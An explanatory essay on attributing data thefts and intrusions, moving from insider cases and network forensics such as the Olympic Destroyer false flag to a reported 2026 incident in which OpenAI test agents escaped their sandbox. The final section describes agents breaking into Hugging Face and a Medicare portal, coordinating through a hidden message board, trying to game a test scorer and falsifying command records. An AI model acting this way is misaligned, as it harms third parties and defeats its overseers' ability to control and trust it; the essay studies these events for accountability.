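A company can sue a suspected insider without waiting for prosecutors. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had resigned to join OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that on 25 July, three days before he resigned, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system, and that he renamed files and deleted his browser history to hide it. xAI says that it discovered the copying in August, when it reviewed its security software logs, and that Li then admitted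 it in a handwritten document at a meeting his own lawyer attended.

If that account is right, xAI noticed the theft in about two and a half weeks, while Google missed Ding's for nineteen months. xAI may have been faster partly because it was checking the laptop of someone who had just left for a rival, whereas Google had no such reason to check Ding's until the end. xAI's claims are still allegations in a civil case, where it has to show only that its version is more likely than not. In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. That order protects xAI while the case continues and is not a ruling on who is right.

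xAI had more trouble one level up. It brought a separate suit against OpenAI, which it accused of hiring its staff to get at its secrets. In February 2026 the same judge dismissed that complaint, with permission to file a better one, because it described what former xAI employees had done and too little that OpenAI had done itself. A rival that hires an engineer with a copied file may have asked for the file, may have learned of it later, or may never have known. All of these look the same in the logs of the company that lost it.

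### When the name on the account is wrong

The methods described so far depend on linking the account to the right person. A shared login, like the maintenance account in Dana's laboratory, leaves several suspects. A stolen account is worse, because the thief's actions are logged under an innocent person's name.

Suppose Dana's account copied the weights, and investigators start with even odds between Dana and an intruder using her login. The copying came from her registered laptop, which is 90% likely if Dana did it and 20% likely if an intruder did, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. The login also passed a second check, a code on her phone. Taken alone, that might be 99% likely for Dana and 30% for an intruder, a ratio of 3.3. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of about 15 to 1, or 94%, that it was Dana. But an intruder who already controls her laptop can usually wait until she has entered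 the code and then use the open session. The second check then does little to distinguish Dana from the intruder, so its ratio falls to about 1 and the probability that it was Dana drops to about 82%.

To tell whether an employee or an intruder used the employee's account, investigators get more useful evidence from systems the intruder doesn't control than from ones the intruder does. Examples include footage from the camera over the door, or an airline's record that the employee flew to another city that morning. A guilty employee can also falsely claim that somebody hacked the account, so investigators then have to look for the traces a real intruder would have left.

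A company can also hire somebody under a false name. North Korea has placed many workers in remote technology jobs this way, mainly to earn money for the state. A worker applies with an American's stolen identity, and the employer mails a laptop to a US address, where an accomplice keeps it switched on so that the worker can control it from abroad. One accomplice, Christina Chapman, ran dozens of these laptops from her home in Arizona. US prosecutors said her scheme involved 309 companies and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025, a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

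If a worker like this copied a model's weights, the log would lead to an account and a personnel file in the name of someone who had never heard of the company. The login would come from an ordinary American address. Physical clues tend to give such workers away. Amazon's chief security officer said in December 2025 that his staff had caught one because the keystrokes took more than 110 milliseconds to arrive, longer than they should from a laptop in the United States. Such a delay shows that the person typing is far away, but not where they are. Investigators usually identify the person before the sponsor, but in these cases they may recognise the pattern and be fairly sure of the sponsor without ever learning the worker's name.

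### Ideas that leave no file

The thefts discussed so far require moving a file, but much of what a rival would want from an AI laboratory isn't in a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to "algorithmic insights", its term for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A competitor who learned a year's worth of them could do the same work with roughly a third of the chips.

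The report lists 44 ways to steal insights, and many of them don't involve a computer. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal an insight. A thousand characters of text take up about a kilobyte, and the 1.5-terabyte weights of Kimi K3 are about 1.5 billion times larger. Software that monitors for large transfers can't detect something that small, and an employee who remembers the insight doesn't need to transfer anything. The only record may be that the employee opened a document they were allowed to open, along with everyone else on the project.

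Comparing copies doesn't help much when an engineer rebuilds a technique from memory, because the new code won't match the original's hash. Investigators may know only that a rival now uses the same technique, and rivals often work out ideas themselves or hear them at conferences. Suppose the technique has a 50% chance of appearing in the rival's next model if a former employee passed it on, and a 20% chance if not. Seeing it there then gives a likelihood ratio of only 2.5 in favor of a leak.

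A leak may not involve a thief. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. These leaks include employees saying too much over dinner or in a conference talk. Employees who change jobs also take what they learned with them, mostly legally. Google could ask Ding to sign a statement that he had deleted his copies, but he could not delete what he knew. Zhisuan's pitch to investors mixed knowledge with copying, offering "experience" with Google's platform as well as a plan to replicate it. The 1,255 documents were what made a criminal case possible.

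The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only the parts of the work that they need. It is meant to prevent leaks, but it should also make them easier to trace, because it shortens the list of suspects. Suppose that an idea leaks and investigators find something about one employee, such as an unexplained payment, with a likelihood ratio of 20. The probability that this employee leaked the idea is about 9% if 200 people knew it, and about 74% if only eight did. However, researchers can no longer talk freely to colleagues outside their compartment, and the strictest levels in the report include isolated facilities and limits on travel.

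## How are intruders who come in over a network traced?

A network intruder could be almost anyone with an internet connection, so investigators can't list the suspects as they can list the people who knew an idea that leaked from inside a company. Instead, they study the intrusion and look for earlier ones that resemble it. If it matches a series of break-ins that security firms have already linked, investigators can use the firms' name for whoever is behind them. Connecting that name to real people usually takes evidence from outside the victim's network.

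### From the alarm to a timeline

An investigation often starts with one suspicious fact, such as a program whose hash matches known malware, or a connection to an internet address that other victims have reported. It can also start with a pattern of behaviour, which can point to a particular adversary. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives the example of an intruder who keeps tricking junior employees with emails in the same style, then uses remote desktop connections to reach other computers.

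Responders first have to save the evidence by copying the logs, disks and memory and hashing the copies. Much of it doesn't last, because companies overwrite old logs to save space and a computer loses the contents of its working memory when it shuts down. The victim may prefer to wipe the infected machines at once, which removes the intruder but destroys evidence of their actions. Rid and Buchanan note that investigators can sometimes recover the intruder's commands from memory. These commands may show whether the intruder wanted something specific or was looking for anything of value.

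Some responders watch an intruder for a while before locking them out, hoping to find more of the intruder's servers. At an AI company this is risky because the intruder may copy the weights in the meantime.

Investigators next combine the log entries from mail servers, laptops and firewalls into a single timeline. The clocks on these machines are often out of sync. If a laptop's clock is five minutes slow, the laptop may seem to have contacted the intruder's server before the infected email arrived. Intruders can also alter the times in a log. Rid and Buchanan say this is harder and much less common than encrypting stolen data, so altered times are a clue to the intruder's skill and caution.

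*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) gives an invented example of a timeline. An intruder searches the web for a company called Gadgets Inc. and finds its network administrators' email addresses on public forums. The intruder emails the administrators an attachment containing malware. One of them opens it, and the malware contacts a server for instructions. The intruder then uses that administrator's computer and email address to send the same attachment to the chief research officer of a second company.

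The analysts don't know how the intruder found the research officer's address. They suppose it was in the administrator's contact list, and they mark this step as a hypothesis so they know to look for evidence. The example also shows how easily investigators can blame the wrong party, because every trace of the email at the second company leads to Gadgets Inc., which is another victim.

Real intrusions can also run through several companies. In 2011 an employee of the security firm RSA retrieved an email titled "2011 Recruitment Plan" from the junk folder and opened its attached spreadsheet. The intruders then compromised the login product that RSA sold to other companies. According to Rid and Buchanan, they reportedly used this to get into the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, whose own logs could not have shown how the operation began.

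### The Diamond Model

Caltagirone and colleagues developed the Diamond Model so that analysts could record every step of an intrusion in the same form. Each step has four main parts: the adversary, the victim, the capability (the adversary's tools and techniques) and the infrastructure (the addresses, servers and accounts through which the adversary works). They form a diamond, with the adversary at the top and the victim at the bottom. A line between two parts means that an analyst can use one to find the other. In the basic diagram, no line connects the victim to the adversary, so the analyst has to go through the capability or the infrastructure.

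Analysts call this pivoting. Caltagirone and colleagues give an example with five steps:

1. A victim finds malware on its network.
2. Analysts take the malware apart and find the domain name that it contacts for instructions.
3. They look up the domain name and get the address of the server behind it.
4. They search the victim's firewall logs for that address and find other infected machines.
5. They check who registered the address, which may give them a name.

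The last step often fails because intruders register domains under false names. But if an intruder registers twenty domains under the same false name, analysts can still tell that the domains belong together.

The server in the victim's logs usually belongs to an intermediary, such as a rental company or the owner of a hijacked computer, who may know nothing about the intrusion. The model distinguishes the operator, who carries out the intrusion, from the customer, who benefits from it, and an analyst may identify the operator without learning anything about the customer.

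Analysts link the steps an intruder took against one victim into a thread, then gather threads with similar features into a group. Names such as Lazarus and APT1 are labels for these groups. When a security firm says that Lazarus carried out an intrusion, it may have established only that the intrusion resembles others under the same label. Connecting the label to people or a sponsor takes further work.

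Firms also draw the boundaries of hacking groups differently, so one firm's group may be larger than another's. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) lists four names that researchers had used for the same suspects: Sandworm Team, Telebots, Voodoo Bear and Iron Viking.

### Traces that are cheap to change

A match with an earlier intrusion is worth more if the trace would be expensive to change or fake.

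| Trace | What it may reveal | Cost of changing or faking it |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and domain names | Links to other intrusions | Low: the intruder can rent new ones |
| Working hours | The operators' time zone | Low: they can work a different shift |
| Language in the code | The author's native language | Low: the author can borrow some slang |
| Widely used tools | Very little | None: many groups already share them |
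| Rare private code | A common author | High, until somebody publishes the code |
| Habits over many intrusions | The same team | High: the whole team has to change how it works |
| Scarce knowledge or equipment | A well-funded attacker | Very high: the attacker has to obtain it |

The 2014 US indictment of five Chinese military officers cited the intruders' working hours. The malware on victims' machines contacted its operators' servers for instructions, and the operators turned off this contact at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, a schedule that matched business hours in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan say such patterns are easy to fake but widely used by investigators to corroborate other evidence. That use is reasonable when the intruders had no reason to expect anyone to look at their hours. An AI agent that works around the clock would leave no such pattern.

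Code can be much stronger evidence. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shared important parts with a later spying program called Duqu. Few people had access to that code, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both. Stuxnet's developers also needed detailed knowledge of the Iranian centrifuges, and probably some centrifuges to test it on, which ruled out most suspects.

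An intruder's choice of target can suggest a motive. Rid and Buchanan associate stolen credit card details with organised crime, and stolen product designs with competitors in countries that engage in economic espionage. The target is a weaker clue when model weights are stolen, because a criminal gang, a rival company and an intelligence service could all want them. The folders an intruder ignored may reveal more. An intruder who passes over saleable access keys to read notes on training methods probably doesn't belong to a gang that resells access.

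Intruders can also be traced through their mistakes. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once logged into a chat system without first connecting to Tor, a service that hides a user's IP address. The FBI had compromised the chat system, so it got his real address. Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing published evidence generally came from slips like this, and concluded that adversaries "reliably make mistakes". However, almost all their examples come from published company reports, which would be unlikely to include an intruder who made no mistakes.

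### Evidence from outside the victim's network

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three layers. Technical analysts work out how the intrusion happened. Operational analysts combine their findings with other information to explain what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have mounted it. At the strategic layer, senior analysts and officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one layer to the next, because malware may show exactly how an intruder got in but rarely shows the motive.

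Investigators tend to learn why an intrusion happened from other sources. Rid and Buchanan use the intelligence term "aperture" for the range of sources available to investigators. A company that rents out servers has registration details and logs, which police can demand with a court order. If the police seize the server, they may find files from other victims or the address from which the operator logged in. The payment for the server may lead to a bank or cryptocurrency exchange that knows its customer's name. Investigators may also have an informant in the group or listen to its members, as the FBI did when it monitored the phone calls and modem traffic of a hacking group called the Phonemasters.

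Outside sources were decisive in Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions that came to light in 1998. The intruders took helmet designs, atmospheric data and other material from the US Defense Department, NASA, universities and others. The case at first overwhelmed the FBI's investigators. A military team then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings, which it checked for newly installed communications equipment. These sources helped the investigators attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call a reasonable level of certainty. Rid and Buchanan relied on interviews with people who worked on the case, so their account is partly the investigators' assessment of their own work.

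Private analysts can sometimes identify an intruder's sponsor from public information alone. In 2014 a researcher at CrowdStrike, a US security firm, was studying a series of intrusions by someone who used the nickname "cpyy". He used registration data to link the nickname to a man called Chen Ping, then found Chen's online photo album. A folder named "office" had pictures of military hats and buildings, which led the researcher to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, but they note that two other security firms, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of evidence from online identities.

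Publishing the evidence can end an investigation early. When Kaspersky reported on an espionage operation called Careto in 2014, the operators dismantled it within an hour. But publication also lets other firms check the work and compare it with their own cases. Rid and Buchanan argue that governments should release more evidence than they do.

Caltagirone and colleagues present the Diamond Model as a formal method, with measurement and repeatable results. Rid and Buchanan call attribution an art that no routine can fully calculate, and warn that the model's mathematics may imply more precision than analysts have. They have a point, because the model gives each entry a confidence value but doesn't define what that value means, so two analysts could both write "80%" and mean different things. But analysts can use the model without numbers, as a form that shows them what they still need to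 find out.

### Two intrusions at AI companies

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to another country's government, so they did not see the breach as a threat to national security.

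The two anonymous people who described the breach to the Times did not say, at least in print, how the executives reached that view. *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (Fox Business, 2024) and *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) rely on the same Times report, so they don't confirm it independently.

The lack of known ties to a foreign government is weak evidence that the hacker had none, because a government's instructions and payments to a hacker would not pass through OpenAI's systems. The FBI had a better chance of finding such a tie, but nobody asked it to look. The executives' reasoning was also partly circular. They saw no threat to national security because they knew of no foreign sponsor, and seeing no threat gave them less reason to look for a sponsor. Rid and Buchanan write that when a victim sees little damage,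 the search for the culprit may end before it has really started.

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. His warning was about future thefts and is not evidence that China was behind this breach.

Responders made more progress with a 2025 intrusion at Salesloft, a US software company that sells an AI chat agent called Drift. The intruder stole the digital tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software, and in August used them to copy sales records from hundreds of companies. Investigators traced the operation back to March, when the intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account.

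Google's threat intelligence team named the intruder UNC6395, with UNC short for "uncategorised". The FBI used the same label in a warning that September. The intruder had deleted the search jobs used to copy the records, but the logs survived. They showed the same stolen tokens in use at many companies, along with recurring internet addresses and software names, and searches for passwords and access keys. This is good evidence that a single operation affected all these companies, but the label covers only that operation and does not identify a person or a sponsor.

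### Olympic Destroyer

The Salesloft investigators were linking thefts that had all come through one product. Blaming an established group for new malware because it resembles the group's earlier work is riskier, since someone may have faked the resemblance.

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went down, so people couldn't print their tickets, and reporters at the ceremony lost their wifi. Researchers called the malware Olympic Destroyer and soon found that it resembled the work of several known groups.

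Talos, Cisco's security research arm, reviewed these resemblances. When Olympic Destroyer wiped a large file, it overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes. Talos had seen this only in malware from Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus, the group associated with North Korea. But 18.5% of Olympic Destroyer's code matched a tool of APT3, a group that researchers associate with China. Its function for generating encryption keys had previously appeared only in malware from APT10, which researchers also associate with China. Olympic Destroyer also spread through networks in some of the same ways as NotPetya, a destructive attack from 2017.

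Some of these matches meant little. The code that matched APT3's tool came from Mimikatz, a password-stealing program that anyone can download. Public reports had already described Bluenoroff's wiping code, so anyone could have imitated it. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, notes that analysts can measure exactly how much code two programs share, but need expertise to interpret the result. Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory and did not point clearly to any group.

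The best match was in the Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to a program to list the tools that produced it. Few people ever examine this header. Analysts at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the one in Olympic Destroyer's wiping program was identical to one from Bluenoroff. Kaspersky says this and other similarities led its researchers to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. According to a slightly different account on Securelist, the company's research blog, the match felt like a false flag from the beginning.

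The analysts then compared the header with the program. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a set of Microsoft tools from 1998. But the program referred to a Windows file that did not exist then, and its start-up code was a kind that only the 2010 version of Visual Studio produces. The analysts built an almost identical program with the 2010 version and got a completely different header. Somebody had copied the header from Bluenoroff's malware.

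The forgers made other mistakes. Another copy of the malware, apparently made shortly after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, had a header that looked genuine. Securelist suggests that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it. According to Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018), Olympic Destroyer used the password "123", while the North Korean attacks had always protected their malware with passwords of more than 30 characters.

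Anyone with copies of the two files can repeat the comparison, so readers don't have to rely on the Russian company that made it. Some may hesitate to trust it because it dismissed evidence against North Korea, and the United States later charged Russian officers with the attack.

### How a planted clue changes the odds

Suppose the code of some new malware resembles that of group A. The probability of such a resemblance is 0.6 if group A did it and 0.03 if someone else did, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. Now suppose that 10% of other attackers would plant the resemblance. The probability of seeing it if someone else did it becomes:

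0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.127

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.6 / 0.127, or about 4.7. If group A was one of ten equally likely suspects, the probability that it was responsible drops from 69% to 34%.

A more distinctive resemblance hardly helps. Even if it never occurred by chance, the ratio would rise only to 0.6 / 0.10 = 6, because 10% of attackers would still plant it.

The usual reply is that it is hard to forge many independent traces consistently. The next table adds a second and a third trace, each with the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.03. The middle column assumes 10% of other attackers plant the first trace but get each further trace right only one time in five. The last column assumes these attackers copy every trace perfectly.

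| Traces that match group A | Ratio with no forgers | Ratio with imperfect forgers | Ratio with perfect forgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 400 | 17 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 54 | 2.2 |

If forgers are imperfect, three matches are much better evidence than one, though far weaker than if nobody planted evidence. If forgers are perfect, each further match makes group A slightly less likely to be responsible, because a perfect forgery always matches and group A's own work sometimes doesn't. Securelist expressed the same idea when it remarked that the matching header "seemed too good to be true".

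The reply therefore works best for traces that a forger doesn't know about or can't control. Published code is easy to copy, and the people who wrote Olympic Destroyer also copied at least one header, but they left the wrong start-up code and sort of password. Fabricating years of conversations for an intelligence service to intercept would be much harder.

This is only partly reassuring. An attacker who just wants to cause confusion doesn't need to leave consistent clues, and Talos named no one for Olympic Destroyer because the clues contradicted each other. It is also hard to know how often false flags succeed, because the known ones are those that investigators exposed.

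### The Russian officers

The fake header showed that somebody wanted investigators to blame North Korea, but not who. In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, a US grand jury charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The US Department of Justice accuses two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. It accuses three others of helping to prepare or send deceptive emails to people and organisations connected with the Games.

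According to the department, the attack came after the Olympic authorities responded to state-sponsored doping by banning Russian athletes from competing under their own flag. The ban was public knowledge in February 2018, so investigators had reason to suspect Russia from the start. But they could not have identified the agency responsible, let alone the officers, from a motive that the whole government shared.

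The department's announcement lists the charges but doesn't explain how investigators identified the six men. It thanks Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter, as well as several foreign governments and the British intelligence services. Technology companies have account records that victims never see, and these may have helped connect the malware to individuals. Stejskal and Faix's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* notes that the United Kingdom also publicly blamed the GRU. This is not fully independent confirmation, because British intelligence had helped with the American investigation and the two governments probably relied on some of the same evidence. The officers were all living in Russia when the grand jury charged them, so a court may never test that evidence.

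## Who is the perpetrator when an AI agent carries out the attack?

The investigators of Olympic Destroyer were looking for people, and a grand jury eventually charged six. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer, read the results and choose the next step. Hugging Face established within days that the intruders were agents, but it couldn't tell whose they were. The company running them didn't realize at first that they were its own.

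### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its logs held more than 17,000 events, most of them small actions launched from many short-lived environments, and the company concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the entire attack. It reported the case to law enforcement but didn't know which model the agents used. It suggested that somebody might have bypassed the safeguards on a hosted model, which its owner runs for customers, or that the agents might have used an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download.

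Neither of Hugging Face's suggestions was right. The agents ran on OpenAI models, which the company was testing with some safeguards switched off. Both suggestions made the natural assumption that an attacker had chosen a tool and a target. But an explanation that nobody has thought of starts with a probability of zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise it.

OpenAI didn't suspect itself either. According to its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this to 16 July, based on an OpenAI conference talk.) On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Agents taking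 the test had broken out of their isolated environment and reached the internet, but nothing yet connected them with Hugging Face.

On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They contacted Hugging Face to get the credentials revoked, and learned that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its intruder. Hugging Face had found the same storage account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation.

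The credentials are weaker evidence than they seem, because the agents used some Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the public internet, where a second thief could also have found them. OpenAI was right to write only that the credentials made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Coincidence is a much less likely explanation for the storage account and the server name. Someone trying to frame OpenAI could have planted its server's name in Hugging Face's logs, but would also have had to forge matching records inside OpenAI.

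### From one agent to seven hundred

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline released on 27 July, still described a single agent that ran on a combination of OpenAI models. By then the company had recovered records of about 17,600 actions. Some came from its own logs and others from logs the agents had left on an outside server they used to launch the attack, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. To Hugging Face, hundreds of agents that shared tools, passwords and storage would have looked much like one.

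The account changed in early August, when OpenAI staff described the company's own records at the Black Hat security conference. They said many agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, as SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) reports. On 26 August, two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one at Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Around 95% ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

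The number of agents matters less for blame than it would if they were people. Seven hundred burglars would each be a possible defendant, but almost all of these agents were copies of two models, and one company had started them. Wijk and colleagues identified one agent that acted somewhat like a ringleader, sending about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. But identifying which copy issued which order would reveal little more about who was responsible.

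The explanation of the motive also changed. Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' targets that they were looking for the test's solutions so they could cheat. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' transcripts, which include the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that could not be completed as intended, and were looking for a way to trick the scorer into passing them.

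Wijk and colleagues write that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. One agent's reasoning, which OpenAI showed at Black Hat, included the words "task impossible, peers doing it". The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion in late July that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. Investigators almost never get such a record of a human intruder's thinking, although what a model writes may not be a complete account of why it acted.

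### What outsiders could check

OpenAI held these transcripts and decided who could see them. It also set the period that the METR investigation covered and could redact any non-public information from the report. The researchers worked on its premises for six days in total. They couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and their remit didn't cover the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Wijk and colleagues write that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

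To test whether OpenAI had given them everything, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their set of about 1,300 transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This makes a large omission unlikely, although both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI.

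The agents had also falsified some of the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain a different command from the one the agent ran. The cases the researchers found were small trials, meant to fool the scorer rather than a human investigator, but a more thorough forgery would also be harder to find.

The three researchers also had far too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, even though copies of the model had taken part in the attack. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk says the analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. A misleading explanation in a transcript could therefore have ended up in the summaries that the researchers relied on.

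Some evidence was outside OpenAI's control. SC Media reports that threat intelligence monitoring had copied 510 files from two public repositories where the agents stored their material. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which outside researchers released on 25 September, uses only public information. It draws on nearly a million shortened web links that the agents created during the attack, according to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*. OpenAI said the activity was consistent with what it was already investigating.

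These sources confirm a good deal about what the agents did on the internet, but they contain nothing about what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, so the public has to rely on OpenAI for that. After the intrusion, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Investigators would also need staff messages and incident records to establish who made which decision.

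### The Medicare portal

Unlike Hugging Face, which knew that somebody had broken in, Services Australia learned of the intrusion into its systems from OpenAI. In June 2026, another OpenAI agent, which was researching medical spending, got into the agency's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved non-public files. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the access to 18 June and OpenAI's email to 10 September.

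Documents that the government tabled in parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. For up to 55 of the 84 days, then, it seems that nobody knew about the access, and OpenAI knew for at least 29 days before the victim did. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that OpenAI found the access during a review of past agent activity, which it began partly because of the Hugging Face intrusion. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed that intrusion, the Australian case might have stayed hidden much longer.

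OpenAI delayed telling agencies because it wanted to give them a detailed account once its investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company needs time to check what its agents did, but Services Australia didn't need a finished investigation to start looking for a flaw in its portal. The agency also needed its own logs to check OpenAI's account, and a victim is more likely to have overwritten its logs the longer it waits to hear about an attack.

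Some of the delay after that was on the Australian side. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they read the message on 11 September. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence service, on 15 September. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email arrived.

Other victims may not have been notified yet. OpenAI said in September that it expected its review and its notices to affected third parties to take months, DT Next reports. Such reporting is still voluntary in the United States, as Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained to The Indian Express.

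### The model, the staff or the company

In one sense, the research model was the perpetrator of the attack on Hugging Face, because its agents chose the target and carried out most of the attack. Identifying the model also helped engineers decide what to shut down. By 23 July, OpenAI had stopped the workloads using that family of models and locked their weights. But a model can't compensate Hugging Face, and it couldn't control whether OpenAI ran it.

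Press reports often called the agents "rogue". Critics object that the word makes the attack sound like something that happened to OpenAI and hides the decisions people made there. OpenAI's report describes many of these decisions. Staff had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and they ran it without the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found unauthorised internet access.

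Responders traced a 27 June monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board and moving through the internal network, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The events that led to the Hugging Face hack began the next day. thezvi, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), was disappointed by how little OpenAI reflected on its decision-making and safety culture in its report.

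The reply is that no person directed the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' instructions told them to use only one specified flaw in the target software and said that they would fail if they used another method. Later the agents took assignments from one another. The impossible tasks were also a mistake, and not one that OpenAI had made: ExploitGym's developers hadn't realised that some of the flaws couldn't be exploited. (Those developers had no part in running OpenAI's test, Hugging Face states in a passage quoted by Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).)

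This is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI set out to attack Hugging Face, but a much weaker one to a charge of carelessness. The staff who let the run continue on 27 June couldn't have known which company the agents would break into, but they did know that agents were misusing the internal network. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

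It's harder to blame an individual. One team saw the message board in May, and the on-call staff dealt with the alert in June. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Each of these people may have acted reasonably on what they knew. But the company had all the information and had decided how warnings would reach the people who could stop a test. That makes OpenAI the best answer to who was responsible, even if no employee meant any harm.

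OpenAI paid for the computing but didn't order or direct the attack, so it wasn't a sponsor in the usual sense. It would be accurate to say that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, without instructions to do so, during a test OpenAI was running. It is less clear whether conduct like this is a crime. Tom's Hardware reports that after the Medicare case, the Australian government sought urgent advice on whether anybody had committed an offence.

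### If an outsider had run the agents

If someone outside the AI companies had downloaded an open-weight model and directed it to attack Hugging Face, Hugging Face's logs might have looked much the same on 16 July. But nobody would have called on 20 July to ask about the credentials, and the transcripts would have stayed on the attacker's machines.

| Who runs the model | Who holds the transcripts | What the model's identity reveals |
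|---|---|---|
| Its developer, in an internal test | The developer | Probably the company responsible, if the model is unreleased |
| A customer of a hosted service | The provider, if it keeps them | Which provider to ask about the account |
| An outsider with open weights | The outsider | Very little |

Identifying an open-weight model would hardly narrow the search. If 100,000 people had downloaded it, investigators would still have 100,000 suspects, plus anyone who had been given a copy. The developer couldn't look up the user's account, because a downloaded model runs without the developer's involvement. Investigators would have to rely on ordinary tracing, such as finding out who paid for the servers.

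An outsider could also disguise a deliberate attack as an accident. The agents at Hugging Face went looking for material about ExploitGym, and an attacker who wanted an intrusion to look like a runaway test could instruct their agents to do the same. If investigators traced the attack to its operator, the operator could say that the agents had acted on their own. That claim would be almost no evidence of innocence, because a guilty operator would be about as likely to make it as an innocent one.

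The agents' original instructions would be much better evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that all or nearly all the agents in the attack had started with ExploitGym tasks, but they could establish this only because OpenAI gave them the transcripts. A state laboratory whose agents had broken into a rival would have little reason to share its transcripts.

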